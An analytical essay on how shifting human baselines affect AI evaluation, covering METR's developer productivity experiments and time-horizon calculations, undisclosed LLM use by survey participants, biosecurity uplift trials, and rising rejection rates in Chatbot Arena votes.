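Suppose a person using AI corrects 30% of the model's mistakes but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. If the model alone scores 60%, the person scores 9 points higher. If a later model scores 90%, the same person scores 1.5 points lower than the model, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to change. The person's lead disappears once the model reaches about 86%. If the person would score 50% without AI, the first model beats that unaided score by 10 points and the later model beats it by 40.

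The real decline would probably be steeper, because a better model's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. Someone who accepts every answer gets the same score as the model, however good or bad the model is.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build AI agents for businesses, such as one that checks supplier invoices against contracts. The researchers had two people attempt each of seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. Participants could question a simulated customer and use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared the participants' scores with the average of three successful attempts by Opus 4.8 alone. They introduce the exercise by saying that benchmarks for agents rarely have non-AI baselines, but the baseline they collected is AI-assisted.

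People with Opus 4.8 averaged 0.58 out of 1 across the seven tasks, and Opus 4.8 alone averaged 0.54. People with the model scored higher on four tasks, and the model alone scored higher on three. With only seven tasks, a gap of that size could be due to chance, so the study does not clearly show that adding a person to the model raised the average score. It remains unknown how well the same people would build agents without AI.

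Even the comparison between Opus 4.8 with and without a person doesn't isolate the person's effect, because the model working alone used different software. Software can change scores a great deal. Claude Opus 5 scored 45% on the benchmark's main measure in the researchers' own harness and 59% in Claude Code. Counting only successful attempts also made the model look better than it was. People helped most clearly in talking to the customer. They drew out 83% of the customer's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Claude Opus 5, the best model on this measure.

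### What other studies allow

RE-Bench is a set of seven AI research tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a post by the creator of another benchmark, METR let its human participants on RE-Bench use language models. The participants' results therefore depend partly on which models they had, and people repeating the tasks today would have much better ones.

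The WeirdML post, by contrast, asks how long the median AI researcher would need to reach various scores on 17 unusual machine-learning tasks without AI. Its rules exclude AI chat, code generation, autocomplete and agents, but allow ordinary code completion and internet searches for documentation, forum answers and research papers. No one had to enforce these rules, because no human researcher did the tasks. The author couldn't afford to pay people, so he asked four language models to estimate the times. These estimates are uncertain. For three tasks, he made his own predictions before seeing the models' estimates, and his were lower by a factor of 3 at the easiest score level and 8 at the hardest.

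METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability. The author points out that people with AI would finish tasks faster, which would shorten the time horizons even if the AI being tested stayed the same.

Rules about search engines matter too. In Microsoft's later diagnosis results, the doctors with reference materials could search the internet, so they may have seen AI-generated summaries unless the researchers turned these off. Readers therefore can't assume that "reference materials" excluded AI.

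One study can collect several baselines at once. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people with little biology experience on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some could use several language models from 2025, and others could use only the internet. The researchers told the internet group to use Google's "Web" tab to keep AI summaries out of their searches. They also tested the models alone and had results from experts, who could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

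Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. But the models often did better alone than when a novice used them, which suggests that the novices overruled good answers or didn't know how to get them. Comparing the models only with the novices who used them would have shown a modest lead, but not how far both were ahead of unaided people.

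### Developers who would not work without AI

An unaided baseline requires people willing to work without AI, and they are becoming harder to find. In a METR experiment in the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider the new results unreliable.

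The experiment used the same method as the first. Developers submitted a description of each task they intended to do on their own projects, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for that task. The developers recorded how long the work took. METR (2026) has data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, whose median experience was ten years. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first experiment.

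Those ten developers completed tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

A bigger problem is that developers kept some of their work out of the experiment. In surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Other developers declined to take part. METR thinks the main cause was higher expectations of AI, but it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

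Randomisation can't correct for developers holding back tasks, because it begins only after they submit a task. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other 30, and all of them would take equally long without it. The true average saving is 21.5%. If the developer holds back half of those 30, the measured saving will be about 15%, and if they hold back all 30, it will be 5%.

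The survey figure of 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not tasks, so it doesn't show how large the bias is. METR believes the bias affects only a minority of tasks and developers, which limits its size. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speed-up.

Some problems arose after randomisation. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, unaided work would look faster than it was. Some developers ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how much time each had taken. Others said the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI, in which case the times aren't for equivalent work.

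METR concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. Participants in the original study were 19% slower with AI on average, while the ten who returned for the later study were 18% faster. The difference is suggestive, but the two figures cover different groups, and the developers who agreed to return may have been unusually willing to work without AI.

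The same selection could distort a human baseline for an AI. If the people who agree to work without AI are those who lose least by doing so, they may outscore their colleagues, and the AI's lead over them would then understate its lead over the profession. Skill loss from using AI would have the opposite effect, because it would lower the scores of those who agree.

METR has considered several remedies. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce this selection, but it would put off even more developers and make the estimate of the effect less precise.

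People with AI also choose different work, which complicates the comparison. In summaries published in May 2026, METR distinguishes the benefit of AI on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work, which can differ substantially. For example, a developer's old 40-hour week of work might now take her 30 hours, making her 1.3 times as fast. She might instead spend the 40 hours on projects that would have taken 200 hours without AI, making her 5 times as fast on those. But her work hasn't become five times as valuable if she would never have thought those projects worth 200 hours.

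METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported larger gains from AI than the experiment found. They said AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt gains of that size, and its first experiment had already shown that developers' estimates of their own speed can be unreliable.

### Participants who use AI without saying so

Researchers who recruit people online can forbid AI and still not get an unaided baseline. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes experiments in which about 50 people on each of two recruitment platforms were given the same five-minute survey. All were in the United States and had approval rates above 98% for earlier work. The researchers' checks flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk as using language models. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related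 internet addresses, a possible sign that they were not working independently.

The choice of platform clearly matters, but the 8% doesn't show that Prolific is safe. It is four people out of 50, so the true rate for that survey could easily be from 3% to 19%. People may also be more tempted to use AI in other surveys. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that in a different Prolific study, one without protection against bots, 45% of participants behaved in ways that suggested they were using AI. Automated classifiers, behavioural signs and participants' own reports gave different estimates of how common AI use was.

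Precautions don't reliably keep participants from using language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of researchers who collect data through crowdsourcing. Of the 44 who had noticed participants using language models, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken precautions when they designed their studies. Only five used automated detection tools. More experienced researchers were more likely to report the problem, which suggests that some of the others had missed it.

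The effect on a baseline is easy to calculate if the amount of AI use is known. When a share q of participants copy their answers from an AI, the measured average is:

measured average = (1 − q) × unaided average + q × average of the copied answers

Suppose people average 60% unaided and copied answers average 90%. If 8% of participants copy, the baseline is 62.4%, and if 45% do, it is 73.5%. An evaluator who saw this rise over a few years might think that people had improved, as they did during the Flynn effect, but only the share who cheated would have changed. A model that scored 70% throughout would also seem to have fallen below human level.

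To solve the equation for the unaided average, researchers would have to know q, the share of participants who copied. A measured average of 66% implies an unaided average of about 63% if one participant in ten copied, and about 56% if three in ten did. Removing suspicious participants can make the baseline too low, because people who give unusually good answers may look like AI users.

Testing people in person, as ARC Prize did, makes the rules easier to enforce. It costs more and limits who can take part, but for a claim about unaided people, a small supervised sample may be more useful than a large one in which nobody knows who had help.

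### An older model as the control

If too few people will work without AI, researchers can compare people using a new model with people using an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this method. METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data.

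Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight:

speed-up = 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

The design avoids the main problems of the developer experiment. Nobody has to give up AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to refuse, and METR chooses the task, so participants can't hold any back. METR could also repeat the experiment with a 2027 model and keep the older model, Opus 4.6, as the control, to measure progress against the same assistant.

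But the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If both models slowed people down, as the tools of early 2025 seem to have done in METR's first experiment, Fable 5 could still appear 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6. If another study found that Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as without AI, multiplying the two results would give a total of 2.7, but this would be right only if the tasks, the people and the standard of work were comparable.

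A speed-up measured this way also depends on how quickly progress slows. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut a script's running time from 100 minutes to 50 in the first four hours, but only to 48 in the next four. People with Fable 5 who reached 48 minutes after 4.4 hours would count as 1.8 times as fast, although their script would then be less than two minutes faster. Reporting both groups' results throughout the eight hours would show how large the advantage was.

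The choice of task also limits the result. Anyone can quickly check whether a script runs faster, and models tend to do well when they can test their own work. The gain might be smaller for choosing a research question, where feedback comes late. Because METR counted active human time, a model that works longer unattended could save people effort without finishing the job sooner.

An older model works as a control only while people can still use it. If its developer withdraws it or changes the software around it, later participants won't have the same assistant. They may also be out of practice with weaker models and, for example, trust the older one with tasks it can't do. This would exaggerate the newer model's advantage.

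Researchers can also estimate unaided times and measure only the people who have AI. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of building a simple interpreter for the programming language JavaScript, which might have taken an unaided person in 2022 about 80 hours. Researchers would then time someone doing it with the latest AI. The proposal's estimated cost is roughly $10,000 per new model for 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI.

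This approach is inexpensive, and it ties the baseline to a date. But any error in the 80-hour estimate changes the result proportionally. If someone with AI finishes in eight hours, the estimated speed-up is 10. If the task would really have taken 27 hours without AI, the speed-up is about 3.4. An error of that size is plausible, because the WeirdML author's estimates differed from the language models' by a factor of 3 to 8. Timing even a few unaided people on some of the tasks would show whether the estimates are roughly right.

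### Safety thresholds and the control group

AI developers face the same choice of control group when they assess whether a model is dangerous. One concern is uplift, the extra ability a model gives to someone who wants to cause harm. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials with novices showed notable uplift in tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to a stricter safety classification for Claude Opus 4. The uplift measured in a trial depends on what the control group is allowed to use.

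Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, took unusual care in defining their control group. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that represent steps in producing a virus. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube.

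The researchers blocked language models on the control group's laptops and on the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them, so that nobody could get outside help. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 still reported occasionally using AI to help them study, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues tracked model use on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere, although most participants on the written tasks worked in person and had little reason to cheat.

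In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed the three core tasks. Only nine participants succeeded in total, too few to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's chance of success relative to the control group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers also analyzed all five tasks together, which they hadn't planned to do, and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

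Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, which is evidence against the concern that people without AI tried less hard because they knew which group they were in. Lower effort in that group would have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Over time, though, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the people who had it became less convinced that it did.

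Both studies let the control group use the internet but not language models, so the control group's definition probably doesn't explain why Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit. A likelier reason is that their participants worked on a computer, while Hong and colleagues' had to handle cells and equipment.

A control group without AI measures a model's total uplift. A company deciding whether to release a new model may care more about how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing ones. A good argument for that comparison is that holding back a model prevents little harm if an equally helpful one is available elsewhere.

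But a company that always compares a new model with the previous one can miss a large cumulative change. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a dangerous task without AI, and the company's limit is a doubling of that rate. Each release raises the success rate by a fifth over the last:

5% × 1.2⁴ ≈ 10.4%

After four releases, the rate has more than doubled, though no single comparison showed an increase of more than 20%. The control group has improved along with the models, much as renorming keeps the average IQ at 100 while performance rises. Reporting uplift over both the previous model and a control group without AI would show the cumulative increase.

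Naming a year in the safety framework also keeps the baseline from shifting. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measured the help a model gives to novices against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, referred to a non-AI baseline, such as search engines and textbooks, but set no date. The meaning of that baseline has since shifted because search engines can now answer questions with AI.

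Even a dated baseline becomes harder to reproduce over time. Researchers can block language models, as Hong and colleagues did, but their control group still used the websites and videos of 2025, some of which may have been made with AI. The participants had changed too. All 153 received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups, and many students by then already had experience with them.

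## What happens to time-horizon estimates when the human times change?

METR records how long people take to complete each task and uses those times to estimate the task length at which an AI fails half the time, called its time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If people completed the same tasks faster, the horizon would be shorter, but its doubling time wouldn't necessarily change.

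### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by paying people to do the tasks and timing them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task.

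The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times:

t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. The ordinary average would be 2.3 hours, because it gives more weight to the slowest person.

An AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

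Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a β of 1. It should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Taking logarithms gives the usual form of a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

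The last step is to plot the horizons against the models' release dates. If D is the doubling time in months, the trend is a straight line:

log₂ h = constant + months / D

A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The model's chance of success on a particular 27-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

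*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, contrasts it with item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions jointly from the answers. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. A model's horizon therefore doesn't depend on how other models performed, and it is expressed in hours. But any error in the human times carries over to the horizon.

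### How many of the times come from people

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The number of these long tasks with measured human times fell from six to five, and METR relied on estimates for the other 26.

Human times for shorter tasks are more often measured. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 29% of the 228 tasks as having an expert's estimate instead of valid measured times. That is about 66 tasks, 26 of them long, so roughly one in five of the shorter tasks has an estimated time, compared with five in six of the long ones.

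Estimates are less accurate than measurements, though the gap may be smaller than expected. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. The bigger advantage of measuring is that errors partly cancel out over repeated attempts, so with four successful attempts the factor of 3 shrinks to about 1.7.

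Noise also pushes up the top of the scale. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many that METR overestimated, just as the highest scorers on an exam include many who were lucky. METR's rough correction for this lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the true figure could be from 0% to 60%. When METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

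*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task suite.

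The November 2026 update addressed the shortage of hard tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes the additions as tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the originals, along with more open-ended work. Measuring such times is expensive. At $100 an hour, four human attempts at one 27-hour task would cost $10,800, and some would probably fail.

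Human times also depend on whether people had AI assistance, as they did on RE-Bench, the source of some of the older tasks. If the times for the new tasks assume AI assistance, unaided people would need longer than 27 hours, and if they assume none, people with current tools would probably need less.

The source of the human times can affect whether a forecast looks right. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were "much too conservative". The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original number, but it comes from different tasks. To judge the forecast, we'd need to know whether 27 hours on the new tasks means the same as 27 hours on the old ones.

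### If people become twice as fast

Suppose METR timed people again on every task and found them k times faster. A task of length t would now have length t/k. The AI's chance of success on it would stay the same, and the curve depends only on the ratio of t to h:

(t/k) / (h/k) = t/h

Dividing every horizon by k therefore gives exactly as good a fit to the results as before. The trend line moves down but keeps its slope, because log₂(h/k) = log₂ h − log₂ k. If k is 2, the 27-hour horizon becomes 13.5 hours and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months.

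The new measurements would also delay the date at which models reach any given horizon:

delay = D × log₂ k

If people became twice as fast (k = 2), the delay would be one doubling time, or 3.6 months. If they became 1.8 times as fast on every task, using the figure from METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5, the delay would be about three months. Even large changes in human speed have a modest effect on dates while horizons are growing this quickly.

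### If long tasks change more than short ones

New tools or skills may save a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones. A simple way to represent this is to replace each time t with:

t′ = c × t^a

If a is below 1, long tasks shrink more in proportion. Taking logarithms gives log t′ = log c + a log t, so the new times are a stretched or compressed version of the old ones on a log scale. The horizon changes in the same way, h′ = c × h^a, while β becomes β/a. The trend is then:

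log₂ h′ = constant + a × months / D

The doubling time is therefore D/a. With a = 0.9, it rises from 3.6 months to 4. The table shows the effect on two horizons, with times in hours:

| Change in human times | A 1-hour horizon becomes | A 27-hour horizon becomes | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 27 hours | 3.6 months |
| Twice as fast on everything (k = 2) | 30 minutes | 13.5 hours | 3.6 months |
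| t becomes t^0.9 | 1 hour | 19.4 hours | 4 months |
| Both | 30 minutes | 9.7 hours | 4 months |

These results assume that METR times every task again. If it timed only the new ones, the suite would mix two time scales. Suppose a suite's short tasks have times from 2024, and METR adds long tasks timed in 2026 with people who are twice as fast. A horizon that would have been 16 hours on the old scale would come out at about eight. If the horizon on the old scale had grown from one hour to 16 in 14.4 months, it would have doubled four times, once every 3.6 months, but the plot would show only three doublings, one every 4.8 months.

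People might also keep getting faster. If their speed doubled every K months and METR retimed them continually, the doubling time relative to current people would be D′, where:

1/D′ = 1/D − 1/K

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months on the old human times (D) and human times halve every 12 months (K), the horizon doubles about every 5.1 months on updated human times (D′). If METR kept the old times, its plot would still show a doubling time of 3.6 months, but it would measure AI against the time earlier professionals needed. An old IQ norm has the same limitation, because it compares test-takers with an earlier population.

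### Failed attempts and stronger testers

METR's analysis treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable.

Time-horizon estimates depend partly on how failed human attempts are treated. METR leaves them out, which tends to make tasks look shorter than they are. If one person finishes a task in three hours and another gives up after eight, the recorded length is three hours, although the second person would have needed more than eight. Including failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR excludes them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and we learn little about how long the work takes from someone who stopped because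 of a faulty computer. The right correction therefore depends on why people failed, and is probably between zero and 47%.

Differences between people have a larger effect. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between testers would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could become about 5 hours or about 28 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the date at which models reach a given horizon would move by about 4.3 months.

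ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had stronger people working on the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If so, their times would be shorter than the weaker group's would have been on the same tasks, which would compress the top of the scale. Suppose the people timed on 27-hour tasks were 1.5 times as fast as those timed on one-hour tasks. Using the weaker group throughout would turn 27 hours into 40.5, which corresponds to an a of about 1.12. The doubling time would then be 3.2 months, so METR would have slightly understated the pace of progress. Overestimating the lengths of the longest tasks would have the opposite effect.

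### Longer tasks aren't always harder for AI

Changing the tasks in the suite can affect the trend more than any of ErnestScribbler's adjustments did. When METR moved to its 228-task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. The mix matters because two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI.

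Nguyen and Fithian examined this relationship using results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability. The curve was close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

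The researchers checked that the curve wasn't just fitting noise by predicting results on groups of related tasks left out of the fitting. Their two models did better than the straight-line model on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement was in predictions for AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the finding casts more doubt on the size of earlier jumps than on the size of recent ones.

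Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth. After rescaling, their estimates of α were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), so METR's method seems to track how capable the models are, even where the conversion into human minutes is inaccurate.

The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI could change again beyond the current range. If 100-hour tasks were barely harder for AI than 30-hour ones, horizons could jump with little gain in ability. Past data can't rule this out. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an earlier reanalysis, found four reasonable models that fitted the data equally well and gave similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts.

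### Comparing AI with people's success rates

People also fail at long tasks, but METR's 50% threshold doesn't account for how often. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining the horizon as the length of the longest tasks on which a model still succeeds more often than METR's human testers. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

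This sounds like a more direct test of human-level performance, but it depends far more on the baseline. If people's success rates follow a curve of the same kind, the two curves cross at a length t* given by:

log t* = (β_AI × log h_AI − β_people × log h_people) / (β_AI − β_people)

When the slopes are similar, the denominator is close to zero, so a small change in people's results can move the crossing a long way. Suppose the slopes are 0.6 for the AI and 0.5 for people, and both succeed half the time on four-hour tasks. The curves cross at four hours. If better-motivated people succeeded half the time on eight-hour tasks, the crossing would drop to 7.5 minutes. By comparison, if people became twice as fast, METR's horizon would only halve.

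Real estimates are similarly unstable. According to a LessWrong discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon relative to people would be only 35.9 minutes if well-paid people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The projected date for reaching human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

### The case for the scale

METR makes many of these criticisms itself. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would add about 25% to task lengths. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's testers. So would people who already knew the project, because the testers started each task without background knowledge. METR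 therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

Human time also predicts AI success better in some fields than in others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if human time barely predicts whether an AI succeeds on it, because a horizon would mean little. Horizons also differ between fields, and those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

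METR argues that the trend matters more than any single horizon. Its tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, which limits how much errors in the human times can affect the trend's slope. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the corrected times would scale as the original times raised to the power of about 0.92, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 3.9 months. Other capability scales can combine more benchmarks, but their units are less familiar than working hours.

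The defence is weaker for recent progress, which covers a much narrower range. METR's note includes a colleague's warning that errors in the times for long tasks, most of which are unmeasured, could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. If the times are right for one-hour tasks but the 27-hour tasks really take 13.5 hours, a is about 0.79 and the doubling time is 4.6 months. The doubling time would be seven months, the figure METR first reported for 2019 to 2025, only if the 27-hour tasks took people about 5.4 hours. METR would have had to overestimate the times for most long tasks by a factor of about five. Single estimates are sometimes that far off, but a shared error of that size is unlikely.

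## Do the standards of the judges drift too?

A computer can check whether a script runs faster, but no such check exists for an essay, a research plan or a chatbot's answer. A person or an AI model has to judge whether the work is good enough. If the judges become stricter, the result of a comparison between people and AI can change even when the people and the AI perform as they did before.

A model can seem to trail professionals only because judges have become stricter. Suppose judges in 2024 accepted 70% of a group of professionals' reports, and judges in 2026 accept 60% of a model's. The model seems 10 points behind, but if the 2026 judges would accept only 50% of the professionals' old reports, it is 10 points ahead by their standard.

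### Harsher votes on unchanged chatbots

The best evidence that judges' standards drift comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad, before learning the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only votes comparing two models that did not change, either because the developer sold them as fixed, dated versions or because their weights were public.

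Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The overall share was 17.1%. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

The monthly figure overstates the change over the whole period. At 1.71 points a month, the share would have risen by about 26 points in 15 months, but the researchers' month-by-month estimates show a rise of about 18. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, when the share rose faster, and typical pairs were on the site for only about two months. Among the few pairs that people judged over at least six months, the share rose by 1.10 points a month, which is still a large change in how people judged the same products.

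Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Yet the models had improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. In effect, voters renormed the test themselves by raising their standards about as fast as the models improved.

### A threshold that moves

Chen and colleagues explain the votes with a simple model. A voter sees two answers of quality q₁ and q₂ and has a threshold r, the lowest quality that is acceptable:

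vote "both are bad" if max(q₁, q₂) < r

A voter rejects both answers if neither meets the voter's threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose the answers have qualities of 6 and 5. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first, and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, even though the two voters agree that the first is better.

In this model, q is the quality the voter perceives. More rejections can therefore mean that r has risen, or that q has fallen because voters look more closely and notice more flaws. The answers may also have actually been worse, for example because people had begun to ask harder questions.

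If only the judges' standards had changed, people should still have been able to tell which model was stronger. They could in 2024, when the stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner and its share showed no trend (0.00 points a month). Over those seven months, that share could have changed by at most about two points in either direction, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023 the stronger model's share fell by up to 9 points, but that estimate is based on few votes and a small set of early models. The evidence for a stable ranking therefore covers less than half the period.

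### What else could explain the votes?

The researchers repeated the analysis in many ways to test other explanations:

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy, single-question English prompts | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
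| Within the periods between changes to the web page | 1.03 |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| First votes of newcomers, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

A company can run a fixed model with new hidden instructions or a lower limit on length, so stable answer length is a useful check. The web page changed 56 times, but the rise continued between changes. A change in who voted can't fully explain the rise either, because individual voters became harsher. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been, so they seem to have arrived with higher standards.

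The analysis is weakest on prompts. The data contain no text, only labels such as "complex" or "requires domain knowledge", which a language model assigned afterwards. People who learn what chatbots can do may ask harder questions that get the same labels. This would affect loyal voters and newcomers alike, so the results for individual voters don't rule it out. The prompts that many people sent are the closest thing to a fixed set of questions. The rise for those prompts was 1.61 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 3.5, which includes zero.

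Chen and colleagues also calculated how strongly unmeasured features of the prompts would have to be linked to the trend to explain it away. The measured features explain 2% of the variation in votes. If a complete description of the prompts would explain only slightly more, the unmeasured features would have to be linked to the trend 36 times as strongly as the measured ones. If it would explain 10%, they would have to be linked 2.7 times as strongly. Harder prompts are therefore unlikely to account for the whole rise, but they could account for some of it.

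"The same voter" is also inexact, because the site identified voters by network address. An office or a family may share one address, and one person may vote from several. Some of the change within "voters" may therefore be a change of people, and some "newcomers" may have voted before from another address.

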